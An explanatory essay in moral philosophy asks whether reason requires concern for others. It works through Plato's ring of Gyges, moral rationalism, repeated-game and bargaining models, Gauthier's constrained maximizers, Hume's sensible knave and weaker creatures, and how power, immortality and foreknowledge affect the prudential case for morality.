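# Whether Rationality Requires Concern for Others, and How Power Affects the Answer

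## What does it mean to ask whether reason requires concern for others?

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who reasons well must also care about other people. Some hold that cruelty, theft and betrayal always involve a failure of reason, while others hold that a person can be wicked while thinking clearly, knowing all the facts and having consistent plans. Textbooks often phrase the question as "Why be moral?", and Plato gave the most famous illustration of it in Book II of *The Republic*, in the fourth century BC.

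Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions in the dialogue, tells of Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground where his flock is feeding. Gyges climbs down, takes a gold ring from a corpse, and later finds that he becomes invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that both men would end up behaving the same way.

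The story draws on a theory of where justice comes from, which Glaucon reports as common opinion but does not hold himself. On this theory, people gain from doing wrong but lose more from suffering it. Those who cannot do wrong without also suffering it therefore agree to give up both. Justice is a compromise between the best position, doing wrong unpunished, and the worst, suffering wrong without the power to retaliate. The theory implies that a man strong enough to refuse this agreement would be mad to accept it.

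### Three questions about Gyges

The prediction about the two rings concerns how people would behave, so even if every wearer would steal, it would not follow that any of them had good reason to. The story is more useful for the questions it raises about Gyges once he is sure he can get away with wrongdoing.

Glaucon presses a question about the shepherd's interests, which is whether he would have been better off leaving the king alone. People want some goods for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures, and others both for their own sake and for their results, such as health. They put up with a third kind, such as medical treatment, only for the results. Socrates places justice in the second group, but Glaucon replies that most people treat it as belonging to the third. To settle the matter, he proposes comparing an unjust man who has a perfect reputation for justice with a just man who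 has a reputation for the worst injustice. Both keep these reputations until death, and Glaucon then asks which of them was happier.

Nothing in the story suggests that Gyges is incoherent. He wants the throne, sees that he must kill the king to get it, and does so. A rival who wanted the throne and believed he could get it only by killing the king, yet formed no intention to kill him, would be less coherent than Gyges. The British philosopher Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

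Does Gyges have reasons that he fails to respond to? Perhaps the king's death counts against the plan whether or not Gyges cares about it. If so, he is mistaken about what to do, even though his aims and beliefs are fully coherent.

The last two questions are easy to confuse, and in *Immorality and Irrationality*, Alex Worsnip argues that Foot herself confused them. On his reconstruction, she argues that if morality gave everyone reasons to act, breaking its rules would always be irrational; breaking them is not always irrational; so morality does not give everyone reasons. Worsnip objects that this argument uses "irrational" in two senses. The villain's consistency makes the second premise plausible only if "irrational" means "incoherent". But a person can overlook a reason without being incoherent, so the first premise is false if the word has that meaning. Worsnip himself thinks gross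 immorality involves a failure to respond to reasons but need not involve incoherence, a view that Foot's villain alone cannot refute.

### The terms of the question

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act or attitude, whether or not it moves the agent. In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore (2020) gives the example that he will probably need a root canal later unless a dentist treats his cavity now. That is a reason for him to go now, even if he dreads dentists and stays at home. His dread explains why he stayed, but it need not count in favour of staying. A deadline at work may also count against the appointment, and what he ought to do depends on which reasons are weightier. An agent has sufficient reason to do something when no stronger reasons count against it, and decisive reason when the reasons for it defeat the reasons for every alternative.

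Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, aims and intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. She is incoherent whether or not she needs groceries. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the normative reasons one has. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have consistent beliefs and intentions, but he is substantively irrational because he had strong reasons not to bet. Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rational" only for coherence. Adopting their usage could change whether we call Gyges irrational, but not whether he ignored any reasons.

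Prudence is acting for one's own good over one's whole life, as when a young worker puts money she would rather spend now into a pension. Moral concern is giving weight to another being's interests or standing for that being's own sake. In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith imagines that he is on his way to catch a train to a play he has always wanted to see when he meets a stranger struggling with some parcels. He shows moral concern if he stops because the stranger needs help, but at most prudence if he stops because a neighbour is watching.

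An amoralist is an agent that understands moral claims but is indifferent to them. A diner who agrees that it would be wrong to leave without paying, but feels no reluctance to do it, is a small example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the amoralist as apparently rational and strong-willed. Philosophers dispute whether such a person truly makes moral judgements or only seems to, and whether an amoralist can be fully coherent. Gyges may not be an amoralist, since Plato does not say what he felt about the murder. Conversely, an amoralist without a magic ring might always pay the bill out of prudence.

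Moral rationalism, finally, is the view that an agent always has decisive reason not to act wrongly. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house, and the day turns out fine enough for the beach. According to a moral rationalist, if breaking the promise would be wrong, you have decisive reason to keep it, however much you would enjoy the beach. Worsnip finds that other writers apply the label more loosely to several claims, including the much weaker one that a moral requirement always gives some reason to comply, which other reasons might outweigh.

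Even the strong version does not by itself show that reason requires concern for others. If a hell infallibly punished every wrong, everyone would have decisive reason to do right, but that reason could be entirely prudential, and nobody would need to care about anyone else. Worsnip doubts that such a view counts as moral rationalism "in an interesting sense". An argument may therefore show that reason requires right conduct without showing that it requires moral concern.

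### The gap, in two forms

The gap is the set of cases in which reason permits or requires an agent to do what is morally wrong. Reason permits a wrong act when the agent has sufficient reason to do it, and requires it when the agent has decisive reason to do it. An agent may therefore have decisive reason not to do a wrong act, sufficient reason either way, or decisive reason to do it. A moral rationalist holds that agents always have decisive reason not to act wrongly. Someone who argues only that reason never requires wrongdoing leaves open whether reason sometimes permits it.

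A case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the middle position, that reason permits concern for others without requiring it. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) supposes that you and a stranger, Black, are trapped in slowly collapsing wreckage, and that rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If the choice were yours, he believes, you would have sufficient reason to choose either. Saving your leg would be much better for you, but you could also rationally regard Black's well-being as mattering as much as your own, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. Parfit concludes that the rescuers ought to save Black. If we also assume, as he does not, that it would be wrong of you to choose your leg, then reason would permit you to act wrongly without requiring it. Parfit thinks that there are often no precise truths about how strong one reason is compared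 with another, so the range of rational choices can be wide, and such cases need not be rare ties between exactly equal reasons.

Writers on the subject easily slip between the two forms. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, reports in one note that Parfit thought morality would be undermined if we often had *sufficient* reason to act wrongly. In another note, citing the same pages of Parfit, Portmore gives the condition as often having *decisive* reason to do so. If people often had decisive reason to act wrongly, morality would often be bad advice, whereas if they often had merely sufficient reason, they could often reasonably either follow it or not.

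Philosophers have defended both kinds of gap. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, concluded "reluctantly" that moral reasons are not always the strongest, so that sometimes, everything considered, one should not be moral. According to a review of Dale Dorsey's *The Limits of Moral Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dorsey denies that we are always required, all things considered, to do what morality requires. He thinks that whether we are always even permitted to do it depends on the projects and commitments we have voluntarily taken on. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick ended his *Methods of Ethics* with the conflict between morality and self-interest, and Hooker judges that he had no wholly satisfactory answer to it.

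The definition of the gap assumes that "wrong" has a meaning of its own. Hooker separates a broad sense of "morality", meaning whatever one has most reason to do, from a narrow sense that contrasts with prudence and etiquette and concerns such things as assault, lying and broken promises. The broad sense rules out a gap by definition, so the narrow sense is the one that matters here. A subtler way to close the gap is to adjust morality. On Smith's account, an act is forbidden only if the moral reasons against it outweigh all the reasons for it. So if the play matters enough, walking past the stranger with the parcels is not wrong. That may be right about parcels, but applied to Gyges it would mean that a sufficiently attractive throne made the murder permissible, and few people would accept that as an answer to Glaucon. A rationalist who takes this route has to show that the reasons against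 murder outweigh the reasons for seizing any throne, however attractive.

The definition also needs a plain "ought" that is neither moral nor prudential, which some philosophers deny exists. Portmore illustrates their view with a chess player in check. The player ought to move his king according to the rules of chess, resign according to etiquette, offer a draw according to self-interest, and pick up his phone because he promised to text his wife. On this view, each "ought" holds only from its own standpoint and no further standard settles conflicts between them, so there would be no fact about whether Gyges should, all things considered, have spared the king. Portmore replies that ordinary speakers rarely attach qualifiers like "morally" or "prudentially" to "ought". This is weak evidence, though people who hesitate between keeping a promise and spending a day at the beach do at least seem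 to be asking a single question.

### Power, immortality and foreknowledge as tests

Glaucon's ring of invisibility frees Gyges from the fear of witnesses, but that fear is only one of the things that keep people honest. Gyges still has to sleep, can be injured, will eventually die, and cannot be sure the queen is loyal. We can extend the thought experiment by imagining an agent that nobody can harm, one that never dies, or one that foresees everything. Each change removes a feature of human life (vulnerability, a limited lifespan, or uncertainty) that an argument for morality may depend on without anyone having noticed.

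The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reasoned in this way about vulnerability in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Given that people want to survive, he argued, certain plain facts about them give them reasons to have certain rules. They can kill one another, and no one is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. These facts could have been otherwise. Some animals have shells that almost fully protect them from attack by their own kind, and if people became like that, "one obvious reason" for the rule against killing would vanish.

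Hart imagined everyone becoming safe at once. By contrast, nobody can hurt a very powerful agent, but it can still hurt everyone else. It therefore loses its reason to restrain itself in exchange for restraint from others. Any reason that lies in what killing does to the victim is unaffected, because the victims are as easy to kill as before. The two arguments for restraint thus support the same conduct for ordinary people but can support different conduct for a very powerful agent.

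Immortality affects arguments that appeal to death or the afterlife. In *The Republic*, Glaucon's brother Adeimantus raises the threat of punishment in the world below and imagines a clever young man replying that sacrifices can bribe the gods. An agent that never dies would not face that punishment, so it would not need the bribe. But it would also have endless time in which to suffer other consequences of its actions, so immortality need not favour the wrongdoer.

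Adeimantus' young man admits that hiding wickedness is often difficult, but an agent that foresaw everything would know exactly which wrongs would stay hidden, and could commit those without fear of being caught. It could not, however, use ignorance as an excuse. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe a drinker whose glass holds petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. The facts count against drinking but his evidence counts in favour, so he is not irrational to drink. If an agent's evidence included all the facts, the facts and its evidence would always support the same act, and ignorance of the circumstances could not explain why it ignored a reason. It is harder to say whether knowing all the ordinary facts would also mean knowing which of them are reasons, and philosophers who disagree about Gyges tend to disagree about that too.

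An argument that fails one of these tests may still be a good argument for human beings, who are vulnerable, mortal and unsure of the future. The failure limits whom the argument applies to, but some other reason for concern may still pass the test. The tests also risk removing too much. Hart pointed out that without the general wish to live, ideas such as danger, harm and benefit would lose their present meaning, so what could count as good or bad may be different for an utterly invulnerable being.

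### Five families of answer

The self-interested answer is that an agent has reason to be moral only so far as being moral is good for that agent. The Humean answer, after David Hume, is that all of an agent's reasons depend on what it wants, or would want after informed and coherent deliberation, so Gyges has reason to spare the king only if doing so serves something he cares about. The Kantian answer, after Immanuel Kant, is that moral requirements bind every agent because anyone who chooses and acts at all is committed to them. The contractualist answer is that morality consists of principles for living together that everyone could accept, and that these principles bind each person because everyone could accept them. The objectivist answer, which Parfit defends, is that reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing, and that everyone has reason to care about the well-being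 of others, among other things.

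## Does it pay to be moral, and does the answer change with power?

The self-interested answer requires only that an agent look after itself. Its defenders hold that an agent gains more by dealing fairly with others than by cheating them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show exactly when this is true and how much it depends on the two sides being roughly equal in strength.

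The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) introduces the basic difficulty with a story by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass while the enemy advances. If both stay, they will halt the advance but will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy will capture them. If only one stays, he will die and the other will escape unharmed. Each soldier does better by fleeing, whatever the other does, but if both flee, they end up worse off than if both had stayed. Game theorists call any situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

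### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

The soldiers face their choice once, but two farmers who could help each other with the harvest face a similar choice every year. Suppose that a farmer who receives help and gives none gets a payoff of 5, and the neighbour he cheats gets 0. If both help, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. In any single year, each farmer does better by not helping.

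Now suppose that each farmer follows a simple policy, which is to help as long as the other has always helped, and never again after being cheated. Let *w* be the weight a farmer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It reflects both his patience and the chance that there will be a next year: a perfectly patient farmer who thinks his neighbour is 40% likely to sell up has a *w* of 0.6. If he always helps, his payoffs add up to

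3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

If he cheats now, he gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Helping is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. In general, *w* must be at least the gain from cheating once (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating successfully and from open conflict (5 − 1).

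A farmer who gives next year at least half the weight of this one therefore has a prudential reason to help, even if he cares nothing for his neighbour. The calculation does not show that the two will cooperate. If each expects the other to stay at home every year, each does best to stay at home too, and repeated games usually have many stable patterns, some cooperative and some not. The calculation also assumes that the neighbour notices when the farmer fails to help. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it can be reasonable to break a promise once the other side has kept theirs. Hobbes replied that people will not deal again with a known promise-breaker, but a wrong that nobody discovers may bring no retaliation.

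### When one side does well in a fight

The payoff of 1 is what a farmer gets each year once cooperation has broken down. Suppose one farmer hires armed men and can now seize most of what he wants, so open conflict is worth 2.9 to him. His threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95. He has to care about next year almost as much as this year for keeping the peace to be in his interest, because his neighbour's retaliation would only lower his yearly payoff from 3 to 2.9.

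If open conflict is worth 3 to him, the threshold is 1. He could meet it only if he gave every future year the same weight as the present and there were no chance that the relationship would end. If conflict is worth more than 3, the threshold is above 1 and he prefers conflict to cooperation. His neighbour's own threshold may still be 0.5, but her willingness to cooperate does not help her, because she has no reason to keep helping someone she expects to cheat. If all reasons were prudential, reason would in such a case require the strong farmer to do wrong, not merely permit it.

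Her position can be worse than this. If fighting back would leave her with less than the 0 she gets from being cheated, her best reply is to give way every year. The strong farmer then gets 5 a year, so he would gain nothing by switching to mutual help, which would give him 3.

The weak can protect themselves by acting together, but only against being cheated one at a time. The economist Robert Sugden described a policy of cooperating with anyone who has not cheated an innocent partner and refusing anyone who has. Suppose the strong farmer deals with twenty neighbours who all follow this policy, and conflict with each is worth 2.9 to him. If he cheats one neighbour, he gains 2 this year but loses 0.1 with each of the twenty in every later year, or 2 a year in total. His threshold for leaving that neighbour alone falls back to 0.5. But if he cheats all twenty at once, he gains 40 for the same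 yearly loss of 2, and the threshold returns to 0.95. If conflict is worth 3 or more to him, the policy does not help, unless the neighbours can jointly make conflict worse for him.

If cheating would cause the strong farmer guilt equivalent to losing more than 2, even a single betrayal would leave him worse off, however weak his victim is. Plato made the stronger claim that injustice corrupts the soul and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is far from obvious that wrongdoing always does so much inner harm. An agent without a conscience would not suffer this harm.

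The weak farmer might also keep the peace by offering the strong farmer better terms. If he got 4 a year from cooperating, his threshold would drop from 0.95 to 1/2.1, or about 0.48. Power can therefore affect the terms of cooperation as well as whether the two farmers cooperate at all.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Retaliation deters only when the parties will meet again. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational agents would keep fair agreements even in a single encounter, and even if they cared nothing for one another. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what it expects will best serve its own ends. A constrained maximizer does its part in a fair arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs and the arrangement leaves it better off than if everyone went their own way. Otherwise, it acts like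 a straightforward maximizer.

If everyone's disposition were visible, constraint would be the better one to have. Two constrained soldiers at the pass would both stay. In any pair that included a straightforward maximizer, both would flee, so the straightforward maximizer could never exploit anyone. Gauthier called real people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. As Koons (1994) explains the argument, being constrained makes translucent people more likely to seem constrained, and people who seem constrained get more chances to benefit from cooperation.

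Whether those chances are worth the risk depends on the numbers. Gauthier set the payoff from exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff from being exploited at 0. Let *c* be what each gets when both cooperate and *n* what each gets when neither does. Let *r* be the share of constrained agents in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that a constrained agent who meets a straightforward one misjudges it and is exploited. Compared with a starting point of *n*, a constrained agent expects to gain *rp*(*c* − *n*) from cooperation and to lose (1 − *r*)*qn* by being exploited. A straightforward maximizer expects to gain *rq*(1 − *n*) by exploiting others. Constraint is the better disposition when

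*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/[*r*(*c* − *n*)].

Gauthier used illustrative payoffs of 2/3 for *c* and 1/3 for *n*. If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If the chance of recognition is 0.6 and the chance of exploitation is 0.2, both dispositions have an expected payoff of 0.4. If the chance of exploitation falls to 0.1, the constrained agent can expect about 0.42 and the straightforward agent about 0.37.

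The condition becomes much harder to meet when constrained agents are rare. If only one agent in ten is constrained, recognition must be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation, so the first few constrained agents would need to be very good judges of character. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the case for constraint works for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers, but that when two rational agents each choose a disposition, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

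Power affects the inequality by raising *n*, the agent's payoff without cooperation. Suppose an agent's *n* rises from 1/3 to 0.6, while its payoff from mutual cooperation, *c*, stays at 2/3. If half the population is constrained, constraint is now rational for this agent only if recognition is more than fifteen times as likely as exploitation. Once *n* reaches *c*, the agent gains nothing from cooperating, and Gauthier's definition no longer requires even a sincerely constrained agent to hold back.

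The answer also depends on whether others can tell what disposition the agent has. Suppose it hides its disposition perfectly and reads everyone else's without error. Others then treat it the same way whether or not it is constrained. If half of those it meets are willing to cooperate with it, a constrained agent gets 2/3 from them and 1/3 from the rest, an average of 1/2. A straightforward agent gets 1 and 1/3, an average of 2/3. The constrained agent wins no extra trust, and it gives up 1/3 every time it keeps an agreement it could have broken. If nobody will cooperate with an agent they can't read, the two dispositions do equally well. The agent might then have reason to reveal its disposition, but only if it needed something that others could refuse to give.

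### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Gauthier conceded that keeping a promise can be worse for the person who keeps it, but claimed that it is still rational because it comes from a disposition that is good for that person to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) rejects this inference and argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

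In Parfit's main example, you and I live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You try to make me your slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. I turn myself into someone who ignores threats, which is sensible because it makes threatening me pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. I am disposed to refuse, and if I do, we shall both die. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational. He later held that it would be rational only if I still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made my life go better. Parfit therefore adds that the disposition once saved my life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that I should refuse to give you the coconut, even though we would both die.

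Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be good for the agent at the time of acting. That would handle the coconut example, but Parfit argues that it would undermine the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps us while we negotiate an agreement, but once we have to keep our side, we may do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break our word. Most people cannot change their character so quickly, but an agent with fine control over its dispositions perhaps could.

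Parfit admits that Gauthier's view has some appeal for promises, where it makes sense to speak of honouring a commitment. The coconut example may not settle that case, but it shows that the general principle is false. It can be prudent to become a trustworthy person even if some of the honest acts that follow are imprudent.

### Bargaining from unequal positions

Gauthier's agents keep fair agreements, while Hobbesian contractualism is about which agreements self-interested agents would make. It holds that morality is the bargain they would strike, given the power each has. The terms depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party would have without an agreement.

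The mathematician John Nash proposed the solution that is still the most widely used. It is the agreement that gives the largest product when each side's gain over its disagreement point is multiplied by the other's. Suppose that A and B can share 100 units if they agree, and that each cares only about how many it gets. If both would otherwise have nothing, the product is largest when each gets 50. If A would otherwise have 80 and B nothing, the product is 5 × 15 = 75 when A gets 85, 10 × 10 = 100 when A gets 90, and 15 × 5 = 75 when A gets 95, so A gets 90. In simple divisions like this one, each side keeps what it would have had without agreement, and they split the rest equally.

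| Without agreement (A, B) | Left to share | Agreed division (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| 80, 0 | 20 | 90, 10 |
| 100, 0 | 0 | 100, 0 |

In the last row A has nothing to gain from agreement, and B gets nothing. Gauthier preferred a different solution, which also takes account of the best outcome each party could hope for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains. Here it gives the same figures. In the second row, for instance, each side could gain at most 20 and gains half of that. The inequality comes from the disagreement point, not from Nash's formula.

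Parfit points out in *What We Could Rationally Will* that, outside the model, people with more resources or greater abilities would be better able to fend for themselves in a world without morality. They would have less to fear from a failure to agree, so they could credibly refuse any principles that did not favour them. On some questions they would prefer that no agreement be reached. For example, if no one accepted any principle about how much the rich should give to the poor, the rich would keep everything they had, much as if everyone had agreed that they need give nothing.

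The numbers do not show where A's 80 units come from, so Nash's solution treats A the same way whether A is a skilled farmer who can grow them alone or a bandit who can take them from B.

### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume considered the far end of this scale in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought that the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, get all their authority from their usefulness. In his view, if nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would have thought of property, and after a shipwreck, survivors may take whatever could save them, no matter who owned it.

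Hume then imagined a rational species living among us, so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoked it. He concluded that we would not, strictly speaking, be bound by justice in how we treated these creatures. They would have no right to keep anything we wanted and would have to give it up at once. Our dealings with them could not be called society, which presupposes some degree of equality. He still thought that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but our compassion and kindness would be the only check on us.

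Hume therefore thought that humanity still limits how the strong may treat the weak. By "humanity" he meant a moral concern for the happiness of others that expects nothing in return, so the victim's weakness does not remove it. Only the restraint that depended on its usefulness among rough equals disappears.

Hume thought that human beings stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing with regard to them", and that they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Men in many nations had reduced women to a similar slavery, although he believed that women were commonly able to break up the alliance against them. In both cases the stronger party treated a difference in power as greater or more secure than it was. Anyone who claims to be too strong to owe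 others justice may be making the same mistake, though correcting it would not help creatures who really were as weak as Hume supposed.

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that humanity, as Hume describes it, would not be enough to protect weak creatures from powerful ones. Hume allows that we can feel for any creature capable of suffering, but he says that our kindness is naturally very limited and that we rarely help strangers without some interest of our own. He recognises some duties of care, such as those of parents to children and of the rich to the needy. Beyond these, in Zagorac's reading, acting on humanity makes someone more admirable but is not required of everyone who could help. She concludes that Hume's humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". The weak creatures would depend on the sympathies of whoever had power over them,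 and humanity would not restrain a powerful being that had no such sympathies.

### The proviso, and whether the strong have reason to accept it

Gauthier could not appeal to humane feeling, because he wanted a morality that would bind agents with no feeling for one another. Parfit argues that if morality presupposes mutual benefit, then on Gauthier's view it would not be wrong to injure or kill people whose non-existence would have been no worse for us. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

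However, *Morals by Agreement* contains a principle that might answer the charge. Gauthier adapted it from John Locke's theory of property and called it the Lockean proviso. It forbids bettering one's own situation by worsening someone else's, except where necessary to avoid ending up worse off oneself. Someone counts as better or worse off compared with how they would have fared if the other party had been absent.

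The proviso separates the farmer from the bandit. The farmer would have had her 80 units even if B had never existed, so she may bring them to the bargain and leave with 90. Without B to rob, the bandit would have had nothing, so his disagreement point returns to 0 and the division to 50/50. A robber who kills a traveller for his coat also breaks the proviso, since he gains by leaving the traveller worse off than if they had never met. So at first sight, Gauthier can condemn at least some killings of people who have nothing to offer in trade.

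The comparison with absence protects people less well when they are merely in the way. Suppose armed newcomers want a valley where a few herders live. If the herders had never existed, the newcomers would have had the valley to themselves. Driving the herders out keeps the newcomers from being worse off than they would have been without them, and the exception seems to allow this. Gauthier derived from the proviso an exclusive right to use one's own body and powers, which would rule out enslaving the herders. It is less clear that this right would rule out removing them. Parfit had in mind exactly such people, whose existence brings us no benefit.

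A self-interested agent needs a reason to obey the proviso even where it clearly forbids something. Gauthier's reason was that agreements based on coercion do not last. He imagined masters who keep slaves by force, which takes effort, and who offer to stop using force if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off. But Gauthier argued that once the force is gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep to terms they accepted only because of it. Before bargaining, masters who want willing cooperation must therefore give up the advantages they gained by coercion.

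This argument has weight when the strong need the weak to cooperate willingly, as human rulers often do. But MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes Gauthier's case for moral behaviour as resting on its utility to the agent in dealings with others who are similarly disposed, and that utility may be small or absent. Suppose that, in the 100-unit example, A can take a net 80 from B by force, and B refuses any agreement except the 50/50 division that the proviso supports. A has no reason to agree, because it can go on using force and keep 80. B's refusal can give A a reason to agree only if force yields less than 50. Even if force yielded 40, A could refuse B's terms and hold out for the 70/30 division that Nash's solution gives from that starting point, and it is hard to see why self-interest should favour B's refusal over A's.

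Gauthier can thus justify the proviso to some agents who are stronger than their neighbours but still need them, but not to an agent that does better by taking what it wants. He could tell such an agent that the proviso is fair, but that would rely on a moral premise, when his aim was to show that agents who care only about their own ends have reason to accept morality.

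## What difference do immortality and full foreknowledge make?

A farmer who secretly cheats his neighbour takes a risk, because he cannot be sure that nobody will find out. Much of the prudential case against secret wrongdoing depends on that risk, which an agent with full foreknowledge would not face. The effect of immortality is harder to judge. An immortal agent can benefit from a good reputation for longer, but it may also need less from the people who think well of it.

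### The Foole, the knave and the foreseer

Hobbes describes his Foole in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). The Foole admits that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking them is unjust. But he thinks it is rational for each man to pursue his own good, so he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when a man would gain enough to no longer worry about other people's blame or power. One of Hobbes's examples is an heir who kills his father, the reigning king. Another comes from the jurist Edward Coke, who wrote that an heir condemned for treason would still inherit the crown, and that the condemnation would lapse as soon as he did.

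Hobbes answers that if an act tends to a man's destruction as far as he can foresee, a lucky accident that turns it to his profit does not make it reasonable. He adds that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies would not keep a man if they knew he thought it reasonable to deceive them. They would keep him only through errors "which he could not foresee, nor reckon upon". Hobbes rejects rebellion for the same reason. A rebel may win the throne, but he cannot reasonably expect to, and his success would teach others to try the same.

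This reply assumes that the Foole needs allies and cannot tell when they will misjudge him. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to cheat, and others would detect five of the cheats. Each undetected cheat brings in 10, and each detected one costs 990 in penalties and lost business. An agent that always cheats gains 95 × 10 = 950 and loses 5 × 990 = 4,950, for a total of −4,000. An honest agent ends up with 0. An agent that foresees which five attempts would fail can cheat the other 95 times and gain 950. If all reasons were prudential, reason would require that agent to do wrong 95 times.

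Good judgement short of foresight may not be enough. If the agent spots four of the five failures and cheats on the other 96 occasions, it loses more on the failure it missed than it gains from all the successes, and ends up with −40. Hobbes's reply therefore works well against clever people who trust their sense of when they are safe. However, an agent does not have to judge every occasion correctly. If it can pick out 50 that are certainly safe and cheats only on those, it gains 500.

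In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is a good general policy but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied someone who thought this reasoning needed one. He observes that knaves who mean to cheat moderately and in secret often give in to some larger temptation and ruin their reputations. This is a warning about human weakness, and an agent that foresaw the temptation and its own response could avoid that outcome.

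Hume's other answer is that even a knave who is never caught has given up peace of mind and satisfaction with his own character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Because this answer does not depend on detection, foreknowledge does not weaken it. But Hume concedes that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

Hume also argues that a man who could shape his own character would do well to choose benevolence as the desire on which to found his happiness. Benevolence is pleasant to feel and to remember, and it wins other people's goodwill, whereas success in avarice or ambition makes them jealous. An agent that could revise its own desires might therefore have a prudential reason to acquire moral concern. But goodwill is worth little to an agent that needs nobody, and Hume's claim about how benevolence feels is about human beings.

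### Knowing which round is the last

The two farmers who could help each other with the harvest had reason to cooperate if each valued next year at least half as much as this one. Suppose instead that both know the tenth harvest will be their last together, and each knows that the other is self-interested and reasons well. In the tenth year neither has any future help to lose, so both stay at home. In the ninth year both know that nobody will help in the tenth whatever happens now, so they stay at home then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand harvests as for ten.

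The argument requires both farmers to know the date. If only one foresees it, and he is patient, his best plan is to help for nine years and cheat in the tenth. Even a neighbour who suspects this may do well to help him. Suppose she thinks each year has one chance in twenty of being the last, so she expects twenty harvests. If she gets 3 from each of nineteen harvests and 0 from the one in which he cheats her, her total is 57, compared with 20 if they never cooperated.

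In practice, people often cooperate even when they know the end is coming. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, discusses a shop that faces a thousand rivals one after another and can fight each one that enters its market, at a cost to itself. Backward induction implies that every rival will enter and the shop will never fight. But if the shop has fought the first hundred, it is hard to believe that the next rival should ignore this. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a slight doubt about the other player's character is enough to change the result. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to copying their partner's last move. Then even self-interested players cooperate until the last few rounds, because each gains by acting as if they had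 that commitment.

Complete foreknowledge would remove both this doubt about character and any uncertainty about the date. Two purely self-interested farmers who knew everything about each other could therefore end up worse off than two who did not.

### Foreseeing and being foreseen

An agent that foresees everything is in a very different position if others can also foresee what it will do. Parfit imagines a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver around, a stranger, a large reward to take him home, but he can pay her only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. Once he was home, paying her would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. She can tell this too, so he spends the night in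 the desert.

Deciding to keep his word would get the driver home, but Parfit argues that he cannot make this decision, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The driver would have to be someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. As in the coconut example, becoming such a person would be prudent even though paying the reward would not.

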